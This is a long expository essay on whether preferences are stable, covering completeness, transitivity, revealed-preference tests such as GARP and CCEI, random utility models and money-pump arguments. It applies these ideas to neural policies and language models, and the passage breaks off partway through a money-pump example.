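# Are preferences stable? Preference orderings in rational-choice theory and in trained neural policies

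## What is a preference ordering, and when is it stable?

A preference ordering is a ranking of options from best to worst, possibly with ties, that covers every option and contains no loops. Rational-choice theory, the common framework of economics and of much political science and philosophy, explains an agent's actions by its preference ordering and its beliefs. Economists usually assume that the ordering stays fixed when everything else changes, including prices, incomes, the available options and how those options are described. Psychologists have debated since at least the 1970s whether people have such stable rankings. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, which play games, answer questionnaires about what they would rather do, and carry out work for their users.

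Suppose a patient with lung cancer must choose between surgery and radiation therapy. One leaflet gives survival figures. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. A second leaflet gives the same outcomes as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. The patient picks surgery after reading the first leaflet but would have picked radiation after reading the second. Does this patient prefer surgery, radiation, or neither?

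The answer depends on what counts as the same choice. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, use these two wordings to introduce a condition they call invariance, which requires different descriptions of one choice problem to produce the same preference. The chooser decides which descriptions are equivalent. If the patient would see on reflection that the leaflets describe one problem, he or she should make the same choice even without reflecting. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, state the condition as a test that one could run, in which two versions that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together should get the same answer when they see them separately. By that standard the patient has no stable preference between the treatments, however confident he or she felt on reading either leaflet.

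### The ranking and its numbers

The standard construction, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), starts from a single relation, "at least as good as". Write A ≽ B when the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent when both hold. Such a relation is a preference ordering if it meets two conditions:

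- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

An agent who is indifferent between two options has compared them and found them equally good, while an agent whose preferences are incomplete has not compared them. *Preferences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. One way to distinguish the two cases is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should choose the first if it pays ten euros more, because transitivity implies that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Someone who still cannot choose after the raise had incomplete preferences.

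A forced choice hides such gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that if "preference" means only what an agent picks, and the agent has to pick something, completeness holds automatically. If a language model can answer two-option questions only with "A" or "B", every pair gets an answer, but the answer is no evidence that the model compared the two options.

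Transitivity is more demanding than it looks because it covers ties as well as strict preferences. Suppose a drinker who likes coffee unsweetened is given 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each later one with one grain more than the cup before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that the drinker is also indifferent between the first cup and the last, but the drinker prefers the first. Someone who is indifferent between neighbouring cups only because they cannot taste the difference therefore does not, strictly speaking, have a preference ordering over the cups.

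Where both conditions hold and the options are finite in number, one can always replace the ranking by numbers. An ordinal utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. A simple recipe produces one: give each option the number of options that it is at least as good as, itself included. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam gets Cardiff 3, Bangkok 2, Amsterdam 1. The recipe works because of the two conditions. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower. If A ≽ B fails, completeness puts B strictly above A, and B's count is higher by at least one, because it includes B itself and A's does not. The reverse also holds: numbers on a line are always comparable and never run in a circle, so no ranking with a gap or a loop has a utility function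 of this kind. (With infinitely many options the two conditions are no longer enough.)

The numbers represent only the order. If we relabel Cardiff as 100, Bangkok as 2 and Amsterdam as −7, the new function represents the same traveller equally well. Cardiff's 100 does not mean that the traveller likes it more than before. Nor do the numbers measure pleasure. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued at the start of the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with comparisons. Most later economists have treated preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of representing it.

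A ranking of outcomes does not determine which gamble is better, however. Suppose one coin toss gives outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average utility, 3 against 2.5. But if utility is only ordinal, we can change the 5 to a 10, because the outcomes stay in the same order, and then the second toss has the higher average, 5 against 3. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by ranking lotteries as well as sure outcomes and adding two axioms. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses their order. An agent whose ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility,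 which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability.

Differences in utility are now meaningful. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff in both cases, and every permissible rescaling (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant) keeps that ratio. The ratio describes only which gambles this traveller would accept. Two travellers with identical utilities may still differ enormously in how much they care about the outcomes, and the same caution applies to comparing utility functions that researchers fit to two different language models.

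### Trained policies

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In a neural policy, the rule is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights little by little until the outputs do well on some measure. An early example is DQN, which the company DeepMind trained in the 2010s to play Atari video games. It takes in the last four screen images and outputs a number for each joystick action, which estimates the points still to come after that action. The program then almost always takes the action with the highest number.

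These numbers rank joystick movements on a given screen, though they look like utilities. The network may or may not also rank outcomes, such as a high score over a long game, and the fact that DeepMind's engineers trained it on the score doesn't settle this. It was trained only on the screens that come up in playing one game, which are its training distribution. Two networks that played identically in training may behave quite differently on screens outside that distribution.

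A language model is also a policy, whose actions are pieces of text. Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, takes the text so far as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of one. A program draws a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers even though the model has not changed.

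Meta published this model in two forms. The base model had learned only to predict text, from an enormous collection of it, and it continues whatever it receives. Given the opening of an interview with a vegetarian chef, it will produce a vegetarian chef's opinions about dinner. Meta's engineers then put the base model through post-training, the later training that turns such a network into an assistant, using example conversations and people's judgements of which of several replies was better. (Engineers call these judgements "preference data". The preferences in question belong to the people who judged, and it is an open question what preferences, if any, the network ends up with.)

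A prompt is the text a model receives before it writes. It may contain a question, a document, a list of tools or an instruction to speak as a particular character. A model's persona is the character it speaks as. After post-training, the default persona is a helpful assistant, but an instruction can replace it with another, such as a tax inspector. The persona and everything in the prompt apart from the options are part of the context, which is everything in a choice situation except the options themselves. A human chooser's context is mostly external, whereas a language model receives the options and the context in one stretch of text, with nothing to mark which part should not affect its choice.

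### What an agent reports and what it does

An agent's preferences can be learned from what it reports about hypothetical options, called stated preferences, or inferred from its actual choices, called revealed preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to the mind. Most economists did not fully adopt his definition. One difficulty is that people seem to have preferences over things they will never get to choose between, such as which lottery ticket wins.

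The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that an answer to a question can also be read either as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind or simply as verbal behaviour. The first reading is tempting for people, but for a language model it needs an argument, because the network learned from text in which many people report their likes and dislikes, and it can produce such a report without any access to its own states. Suppose a model tells one user that it would rather write a poem than fix a program, but when another user gives it both jobs and time for only one, it fixes the program. The first result is a stated preference and the second a revealed one, and neither is enough to establish the other.

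Some philosophers would object that a machine has no preferences to state or reveal. On the mentalist view, preferences are states of mind, which people and perhaps the higher animals have, while machines, plants and institutions only behave in ways that an observer can describe as choice. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, so on their view a machine has preferences if the best theory of its behaviour must include them. The question of stability arises on either view. A mentalist can still ask whether one ranking describes all of a machine's choices, and a functionalist has a special reason to ask, because a ranking that had to change with every prompt would explain little of the machine's behaviour.

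### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

An agent's preferences are stable over repeated and reworded questions when it gives the same answer after someone asks again, lists the options in another order, or rephrases them in terms the agent would accept as equivalent. The patient with the two leaflets lacks this stability. For a language model, even repeating the question word for word is a test, because its answers are sampled at random. An agent whose answers vary somewhat may still have a ranking. In a random utility model, each option has a latent score plus noise, so single answers can vary while the ranking of the scores stays fixed.

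Stability over menus means that an agent's ranking of options doesn't depend on which other options are available. If an agent picks X from a long menu, it should still pick X from a shorter one that contains X, since the only options removed are ones it didn't choose. (When the menus are budgets, economists test for something similar with the generalized axiom of revealed preference, GARP.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who breaks this rule. She takes the apple when offered an apple, an orange or nothing, but politely takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket. One can restore her ordering by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but if options are redescribed too freely, every agent will count as stable.

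Strictly speaking, wording and order are part of the context, but hardly anybody thinks that the order of a list is a reason to choose differently. It is less clear whether the surrounding task or the persona is such a reason. Stability over contexts means that the ranking holds when the task or persona changes, for example when a model that compared two outcomes in a questionnaire compares them again during a programming job, or when it speaks as someone else. Some of these shifts may be appropriate, just as an actor can choose poison on stage without any change in his own preferences.

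Finally, a preference ordering can be stable over time or through further training. A person who used to rank mustards A, B, C and now likes C better than A has changed at least one comparison. The new order could be C, A, B or C, B, A, so an observer can't tell from this one reversal how much of the old ranking survives. A choice can also reverse because a belief changed, not the underlying preference. Someone who stops buying fluoride toothpaste after ceasing to believe that fluoride prevents cavities still wants healthy teeth as much as before. Unless someone changes a trained network's weights, its policy stays the same, and any difference in its choices comes from the prompt or from random sampling. Further training does change the weights, and it may change a ranking that had held up under every rewording of the prompt.

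An agent can have some of these and lack another. Suppose a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine. When the bottles are 10, 20 and 30 euros, he takes the one at 20. When the 10-euro bottle has run out, he takes the one at 30. He does this in every restaurant, however the waiter phrases the offer, and he will still do it next year. But no utility function over the bottles fits his choices, because it would have to rank the 20-euro bottle both above and below the 30-euro one.

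A hypothetical assistant model can fix a program, translate a letter or write a poem. Under its default persona, it prefers the program to the letter and the letter to the poem, across all wordings and menus, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit its choices perfectly. When instructed to speak as a poet, it reverses the whole order just as consistently. A researcher who fitted the utilities using only the default persona would therefore mispredict every choice the model makes as a poet.

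## How can choices show whether an agent has a stable ordering?

A single choice can't show that an agent lacks a preference ordering, because whatever the agent picked may be its favourite. Two choices can be enough. Take an agent that spends 10 euros on two goods. When the first good costs 1 euro a unit and the second costs 2, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are swapped, it buys (4, 2). On the first occasion, (4, 2) would have cost only 8 euros, so the agent could have bought it and spent the remaining 2 euros on more of either good. It chose (2, 4), which suggests that it prefers that bundle to (4, 2). On the second occasion, (2, 4) would have cost 8 euros, but the agent chose (4, 2), which suggests the opposite preference.

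No fixed ranking fits both purchases if more is better than less. Without that assumption, the agent could be indifferent between all bundles, and it could then buy anything at any prices without contradicting itself. Choices can therefore refute a ranking only if we assume something about it beforehand, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. The usual assumption is the mild one that close to every bundle there is another that the agent likes better.

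The two purchases refute only the claim that one ranking of the bundles determined both. The agent may have changed its ranking in between, made a mistake, or never had a ranking. A buyer who takes a high price as a sign of quality might also sensibly shop like this.

### From Samuelson's axiom to Afriat's theorem

Samuelson ruled out such pairs in 1938 with the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Under WARP, an agent that buys one bundle when it could afford a different one must never buy the second when it could afford the first.

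WARP compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a loop of three or more. Suppose a shopper has 2 euros to spend each day. On the first day apples cost 2 euros a kilo, pears 1 and plums 3, and she buys a kilo of apples. On the second day apples cost 3, pears 2 and plums 1, and she buys a kilo of pears. On the third day apples cost 1, pears 3 and plums 2, and she buys a kilo of plums. She has chosen apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples, yet no two of these purchases contradict each other, because each day she could not afford a kilo of one of the other two fruits. As Peters and Wakker (1996) recount, Jean Ville in 1946 and Hendrik Houthakker in 1950 solved this problem with the strong axiom (SARP), which excludes loops of any length. Buying behaviour satisfies SARP exactly when some preference relation can explain it.

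The shopper's loop needs three goods. *Transitivity of preferences* cites a 1958 proof that with only two goods, WARP already implies SARP, so transitivity adds nothing that the data could refute. Many experiments on people and on language models use two goods because two are easy to explain. These experiments can detect a direct reversal in an agent's choices, but they cannot test transitivity separately, however many budgets they include.

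SARP is also too strict in one respect. Someone who can't tell two brands of salt apart may buy ten packets of one brand this month and ten of the other next month, at the same price. SARP counts this as a loop, though the buyer is merely indifferent. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Hal Varian formulated in 1982, allows such ties. Write xₜ for the bundle that the agent buys on occasion t, pₜ for the prices on that occasion, and pₜ·y for the cost of a bundle y at those prices. Then

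- xₜ R y means that the agent could afford y when it bought xₜ: pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·y.
- xₜ P y means that y would have left it with money to spare: pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·y.

GARP rules out any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ that closes with xₖ P x₁. If the agent bought each bundle in the chain when the next one cost no more, it must not have bought the last bundle when the first was strictly cheaper.

An agent with a utility function obviously satisfies GARP, since otherwise some bundle would have a higher utility than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. For any finite set of purchases, the following are equivalent: the purchases satisfy GARP; some preference ordering that meets the mild assumption above explains them; some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains them; and there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that

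uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all occasions s and t.

We can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle from occasion t and λₜ as the utility of one more euro on that occasion. For the agent in the first example, the cost difference pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is 8 − 10 = −2 on both occasions, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

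When the numbers exist, they yield a utility function. Let U(y) be the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(y − xₜ) over all occasions t. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) = uₜ. If the agent could afford y on occasion t, then pₜ·(y − xₜ) is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most uₜ, which equals U(xₜ). The agent therefore bought the best bundle it could afford. Getting the numbers from GARP is harder. Dziewulski and colleagues construct them in sequence, each from those before it.

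Because the inequalities are linear, a computer can check them quickly. The theorem also shows that some assumptions about utility add nothing testable. Economists like to assume that utility functions are concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less utility, but no finite set of purchases could refute concavity without also refuting utility maximisation.

### The size of a violation

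GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase among fifty is enough to fail it. In 1973 Afriat proposed a graded measure, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which relaxes the test by ignoring comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper than the chosen one. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase of xₜ counts as choosing xₜ over y only if pₜ·y ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. At e = 1 this is the ordinary test. Lowering e removes comparisons, which makes the test easier to pass. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases pass.

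In the first example the rejected bundle cost 8 euros and the chosen one 10, so each comparison counts as long as 8 ≤ 10e. For any e above 0.8, both comparisons are strict and contradict each other. At e = 0.8, 8 equals 10e, so the agent could be indifferent between the bundles and the purchases pass the test. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. This means some utility function ranks each purchase above everything that cost less than 80 per cent of the budget, although bundles that cost between 8 and 10 euros may still have been better. Loosely speaking, the agent behaves as if it had a stable ranking and wasted up to a fifth of its money.

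The index depends on the weakest comparison in a loop. If (2, 4) had cost 9.90 euros on the second occasion instead of 8, removing that one comparison would have broken the loop, and the CCEI would be 0.99, even though the other comparison would be unchanged. Across many purchases, the index takes the value of the worst loop, so an agent who was inconsistent once can get the same score as one who was inconsistent all the time.

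### When random choice passes

A perfect score is weak evidence of a stable ordering if random choices would usually earn one too. Suppose a buyer picks a point at random on each of the two budget lines in the example. The first line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 5) and the second from (5, 0) to (0, 10), and they cross at (3⅓, 3⅓). The buyer commits a violation when each choice lies on the part of its line that is inside the other budget. That part is a third of each line, so the chance of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and a random buyer passes eight times out of nine.

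Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced this random buyer as a benchmark. He defined the power of a set of budgets as the share of random buyers whose choices from those budgets violate GARP. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, show how power depends on where the budget lines cross. If the lines never cross, the power is zero, because one budget contains everything in the other and no pair of choices can conflict. If they meet only at a corner, a violation is possible but very unlikely. Tests on what households buy from year to year often have low power, because incomes grow while relative prices barely move.

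A GARP test is much better at detecting random choice when it uses more budgets that cross in more places. Andreoni and colleagues simulated random buyers on the budgets of two earlier experiments. In the first, where people divided money between themselves and someone else, 75 per cent of random buyers violated GARP, against 9 per cent of the people. In the second, where people chose gambles that traded off the size of the prize against the chance of winning it, 91 per cent of random buyers violated GARP, against 44 per cent of the people. Both sets of budgets could therefore have exposed random choice, and the people were much more consistent than random buyers.

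The same simulations show why a CCEI is hard to interpret by itself. Random buyers averaged 0.88 on the first set of budgets and 0.82 on the second. Many researchers accept any score above 0.95 as close enough to rational, but about four in ten random buyers would exceed that threshold on the first set.

Bronars's random buyer may also be the wrong benchmark, because few agents that lack a stable ranking choose uniformly along a budget line. If their choices cluster far from the points where budget lines cross, a test that would catch a random buyer can miss them. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build artificial buyers by drawing each choice from those that real participants made on the same budget. In their two imaginary data sets, which share the same pair of budgets, a random buyer fails the test about 12 per cent of the time, while the artificial buyers fail 25 per cent of the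 time with one data set and never with the other.

The test in *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) starts from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves at random, and accepts approximate utility maximisation only if the data count against that hypothesis. That seems to me the right default for a neural network too, but it doesn't help with policies that are neither random nor sensible. A language model that always spent the whole budget on the first good listed would satisfy GARP, because a strong preference for that good would explain every purchase. If the model chose that good only because it was listed first, the test would not detect this unless someone changed the order.

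### Choices from menus

Budgets suit goods that come in amounts. For separate options such as jobs or tasks, researchers use menus. The economist Amartya Sen stated two conditions that test menu choices for a stable ordering, as GARP does for budget choices. Let C(M) be the set of options the agent is willing to take from menu M, which may contain several if the agent finds them equally good.

- Alpha: if A is in C(T), and the smaller menu S is part of T and still contains A, then A is in C(S).
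- Beta: if A and B are both in C(S), and S is part of a larger menu T, then C(T) contains either both A and B or neither.

The diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine violates alpha, because he rejects the 20-euro bottle once the 10-euro one is gone. The drinker of unsweetened coffee can violate beta. Suppose he notices a difference of 800 grains of sugar but not one of 400. If he is offered a cup with 400 grains and a cup with 800, he will take either. When a cup without sugar is added, he can taste that the 800-grain cup is sweeter than the new one, so he rejects it but still accepts the 400-grain cup. His choices satisfy alpha but violate beta, because he accepts both sweetened cups on the smaller menu and only one of them on the larger.

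If an agent satisfies both alpha and beta on every menu, and always accepts at least one option, it has a preference ordering. A counts as at least as good as B when the agent accepts A from the pair {A, B}. This relation is complete because the agent accepts at least one option from every pair. For transitivity, suppose A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and the agent is offered all three. If it accepts B, then by alpha it accepts B from {A, B}, where it also accepts A, so by beta it accepts A from the three. If it accepts C, the same argument shows that it accepts B, and hence A. So it accepts A in every case, and by alpha it accepts A from {A, C}, which means A is at least as good as C.

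Beta is hard to test, because an agent that must name one option doesn't reveal which others it would have accepted. If researchers record one pick per menu and treat it as the whole of C(M), only alpha can be violated. They can learn about ties by offering the same menu repeatedly, but then they need a theory of why the answers vary.

### Choices that vary

The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied such a theory in 1927, an early random utility model in which the option with the higher noisy draw wins. Let μ be an option's average utility and σ² the variance of its noise. If the noise is normal and independent across options, the probability that A beats B is

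P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Let the averages differ by 1 and both variances be 1. The difference between the two draws then has variance 2, so the probability is Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.707), or about 0.76. An agent with a perfectly fixed pair of averages would give the "wrong" answer about one time in four.

The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

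P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

In this model, a utility gap of 1 gives a choice probability of about 0.73, because its noise has a somewhat larger spread than the other model's. Once we rescale the utilities, the two models are hard to tell apart in practice. Both depend only on the gap between two utilities, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities.

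Utilities from a Bradley-Terry fit look like those that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from gambles, but the gap between two of them measures how reliably the agent chooses one option over the other. Almost everyone chooses 11 euros over 10 euros every time, so the fit puts a very large gap between the two amounts, even though the extra euro matters little to them.

With noisy choices we can no longer demand transitivity of every set of answers. The usual substitutes are conditions on probabilities. Assume that A beats B at least half the time and that B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time:

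P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the more frequent of the other two:

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)).

The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong condition, and therefore the weak one. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, neither of which is negative, and a larger gap means a higher probability. The same argument applies to any model in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, including Thurstone's with equal variances. With unequal variances, Thurstone's model still implies the weak condition but may break the strong one. For example, if A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 15 for A and 1 for the others, then A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 76 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 69 per cent of the time.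 The ranking of the averages is stable in this example, so a failure of the strong condition may mean only that the agent is less sure about some options than others.

If the noise can take any form, even the weak condition can fail. Consider an agent that on each occasion adopts one of three rankings at random, with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Each answer comes from a proper ordering, but the majority choices form a loop. A language model that randomly adopted one of three personas with these rankings could produce this pattern.

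An apparent loop can also result from sampling noise. If an agent chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and a researcher asks ten times, B will still win a majority in about 17 per cent of such experiments. With hundreds of pairs and a few repetitions of each, some false reversals are almost certain, so a count of loops is informative only when compared with the number expected from noise alone.

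### Coherence as a training signal

Economists built these tests to study consumers, who will answer only a limited number of questions, but a language model can answer ten thousand budget questions overnight. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the tests both to evaluate models and to train them. He starts from results such as Afriat's, which make GARP both necessary and sufficient for utility maximisation. A model that passes has therefore behaved exactly as some utility maximiser would, and no further analysis of the same answers could show otherwise. Nobody has to supply correct answers or human judgements. A researcher generates budgets, asks the model to allocate the money, and computes 1 − CCEI as a penalty, which would be 0.2 for the agent at the start of this section. Training can then push the penalty towards zero.

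Andrews gives two further penalties of the same kind. One applies to probabilities. If a model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, someone who bets half a euro against each gains 10 cents whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.1. The other tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain how the model divides money between assets that pay off in different circumstances.

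The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, which is a flaw for this purpose. Suppose the agent buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), as before, and then (4, 2) at prices (1, 1). Both bundles cost 6 at the second prices, so the purchases violate GARP. But any e below 1 removes the second comparison and breaks the loop, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties have probability zero if the researcher draws the prices at random from a continuous range, provided that the model spends its whole budget and treats each question separately.

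He counts conflicting answers to differently worded versions of the same problem as a violation, so the penalty covers stability across wordings as well as budgets. But he would give the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and test consistency only within that role, since it isn't clear that a forecaster and a shopper should agree. A model could therefore have a different ranking for each role and incur no penalty.

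Andrews presents a procedure and proofs but trains no model. He notes that coherence is not enough, since a model may satisfy every axiom and still have beliefs and a utility function that are "terrible". Many different utility functions also usually fit the same finite set of choices. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example of how little GARP can exclude. For each of two equally likely events, a buyer can purchase claims that pay 1 euro if it happens. Claims on the first event cost 2 and claims on the second cost 1, and the buyer spends 2 on a single claim on the first. The same money would have bought two claims on the second, with the same chance of winning and twice the prize. This purchase satisfies GARP. A researcher can make the test stricter by requiring the utility function to favour the better gamble, but that requirement comes from the researcher's view of what the agent should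 want. Without such a requirement, a purchasing model that spent a hospital's entire budget on the same useless drug every month would have a CCEI of 1.

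## Does rationality require stable preferences?

An economist can assume that people's preferences are stable because the assumption may lead to good explanations, without claiming that preferences ought to be stable. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and claim that an agent whose preferences contain loops or gaps is making a mistake, which a capable enough agent would avoid. Explaining how people shop would not support this norm, which needs an argument that such preferences are bad for the agent that has them.

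### Fixed tastes as a method

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defended an extreme version of the explanatory assumption, proposing that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. They argued that attributing a change in behaviour to a change in taste ends the search for an explanation, and that economists who rule this out must keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They admitted that nobody could prove the thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by the explanations it produced.

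Stigler and Becker explain acquired tastes, an apparent counterexample to stable preferences, without assuming that preferences change. The more good music some people hear, the more of it they want. In Stigler and Becker's model, people get utility from "music appreciation" rather than directly from hours at a concert. They produce appreciation from time and skill, and their skill grows with past listening. Suppose a beginner needs two hours to get as much out of a string quartet as an experienced listener gets in one. As practice reduces the time needed, the listener consumes more appreciation, with the same utility function as before.

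Heroin works the other way round. Past use makes it harder to produce euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If this barely reduces the user's demand for euphoria, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria. The model also predicts that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption relatively little when the addiction is harmful and relatively strongly when it is beneficial.

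The economic writer Gene Callahan (2001) objects that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence. If he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed, but Stigler and Becker would say that his "consumption capital" had changed. The objection is a good one when nobody can measure that capital separately. A music teacher can test a pupil's ear, but it is hard to say what skill someone has acquired when they switch to vanilla. Even where Stigler and Becker's method works, it gives no reason to think that someone whose tastes really did change would be irrational.

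### Paying to go in a circle

The best-known argument for the norm uses a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with less money and nothing gained. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive defence in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which opens with the example of a professor and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each better title costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. He holds contract A when the dean makes him three offers.

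1. The dean offers C in exchange for A. The professor prefers C, so he pays $20 for the swap.
2. The dean offers B in exchange for C. The professor prefers B and pays another $20.
3. The dean offers A in exchange for B. The professor pays $20 again and has his original contract back, $60 poorer.

A professor who knew the dean's plan could stop in time by reasoning backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. Since he would accept the third swap, accepting the second would eventually leave him $60 poorer and holding A. He would rather keep C, so he would make the first swap, refuse the second, and leave with a contract he prefers to his original one.

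Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present a pump that works on the professor despite his foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance, and the meeting ends as soon as the professor accepts one. The first offer is to keep A for a $20 fee, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. At the third offer, he would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first is then a choice between B and keeping A for $20, and he pays the fee, though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. An older pump also worked against foresight, but it assumed that the victim would still trust his own rationality after making an irrational choice. This pump doesn't need that assumption, because under backward induction he would accept at every stage, and accepting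 ends the meeting.

The professor could escape by caring about the whole history of trades, so that "A, after paying for what was free" counts as a separate outcome. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, because otherwise any choice could be excused by redescribing its outcome.

Few people ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson answers that being rational shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force a loss in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. This matters for a trained network because training that rewards good results does not select against cyclic preferences that never affect those results.

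### Options that an agent cannot compare

An agent with incomplete preferences is harder to exploit than one with cyclic preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, imagines an agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to either side doesn't make the agent prefer that side, so the agent isn't indifferent between the two. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either of them.

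Suppose the agent is a woman who owns the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the egg. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar, and she may accept that too. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less. But nothing forced her to make either swap, and the trader took a risk, because she might have kept the album.

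Thornley's solution is a rule that an agent who has turned down an option must never choose anything worse than it. She turned down A when she gave up the egg for the album, so she must now refuse A− and keep the album. Following the rule doesn't require her to act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to the album.

An agent can adopt a rule against choosing any option worse than one she has already turned down. Thornley argues that this rule never forces her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades. Suppose it did. She has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X, so she has to take Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are therefore worse than X, and with foresight she would never have given up X to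 reach them.

A cruder rule is to trade only for something strictly better. This also stops this money pump, but if the trader offers her the album for the egg and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, she will refuse the first swap and miss a free dollar.

Gustafsson's book came out before Thornley's post, but it contains a response. On his view, only the options still available should affect a choice. Once the egg is gone, it is a sunk cost, and taking A− instead of the album is rational. But ending up with A− when she could have kept A is irrational, so the mistake must have been giving up the egg. He adds that a choice can't become irrational because of what someone happens to do later, so giving up the egg was a mistake even if she would have kept the album. The resulting rule is that you shouldn't give something up for a later choice that might leave you with a worse version of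 it and can't leave you with anything better.

With this rule he builds a pump that does force her hand. She owns the egg, and accepting any of four offers ends the trading:

1. keep the egg for a fee of $1;
2. keep the egg for a fee of $2;
3. swap the egg for the album;
4. swap the egg for the album minus $1.

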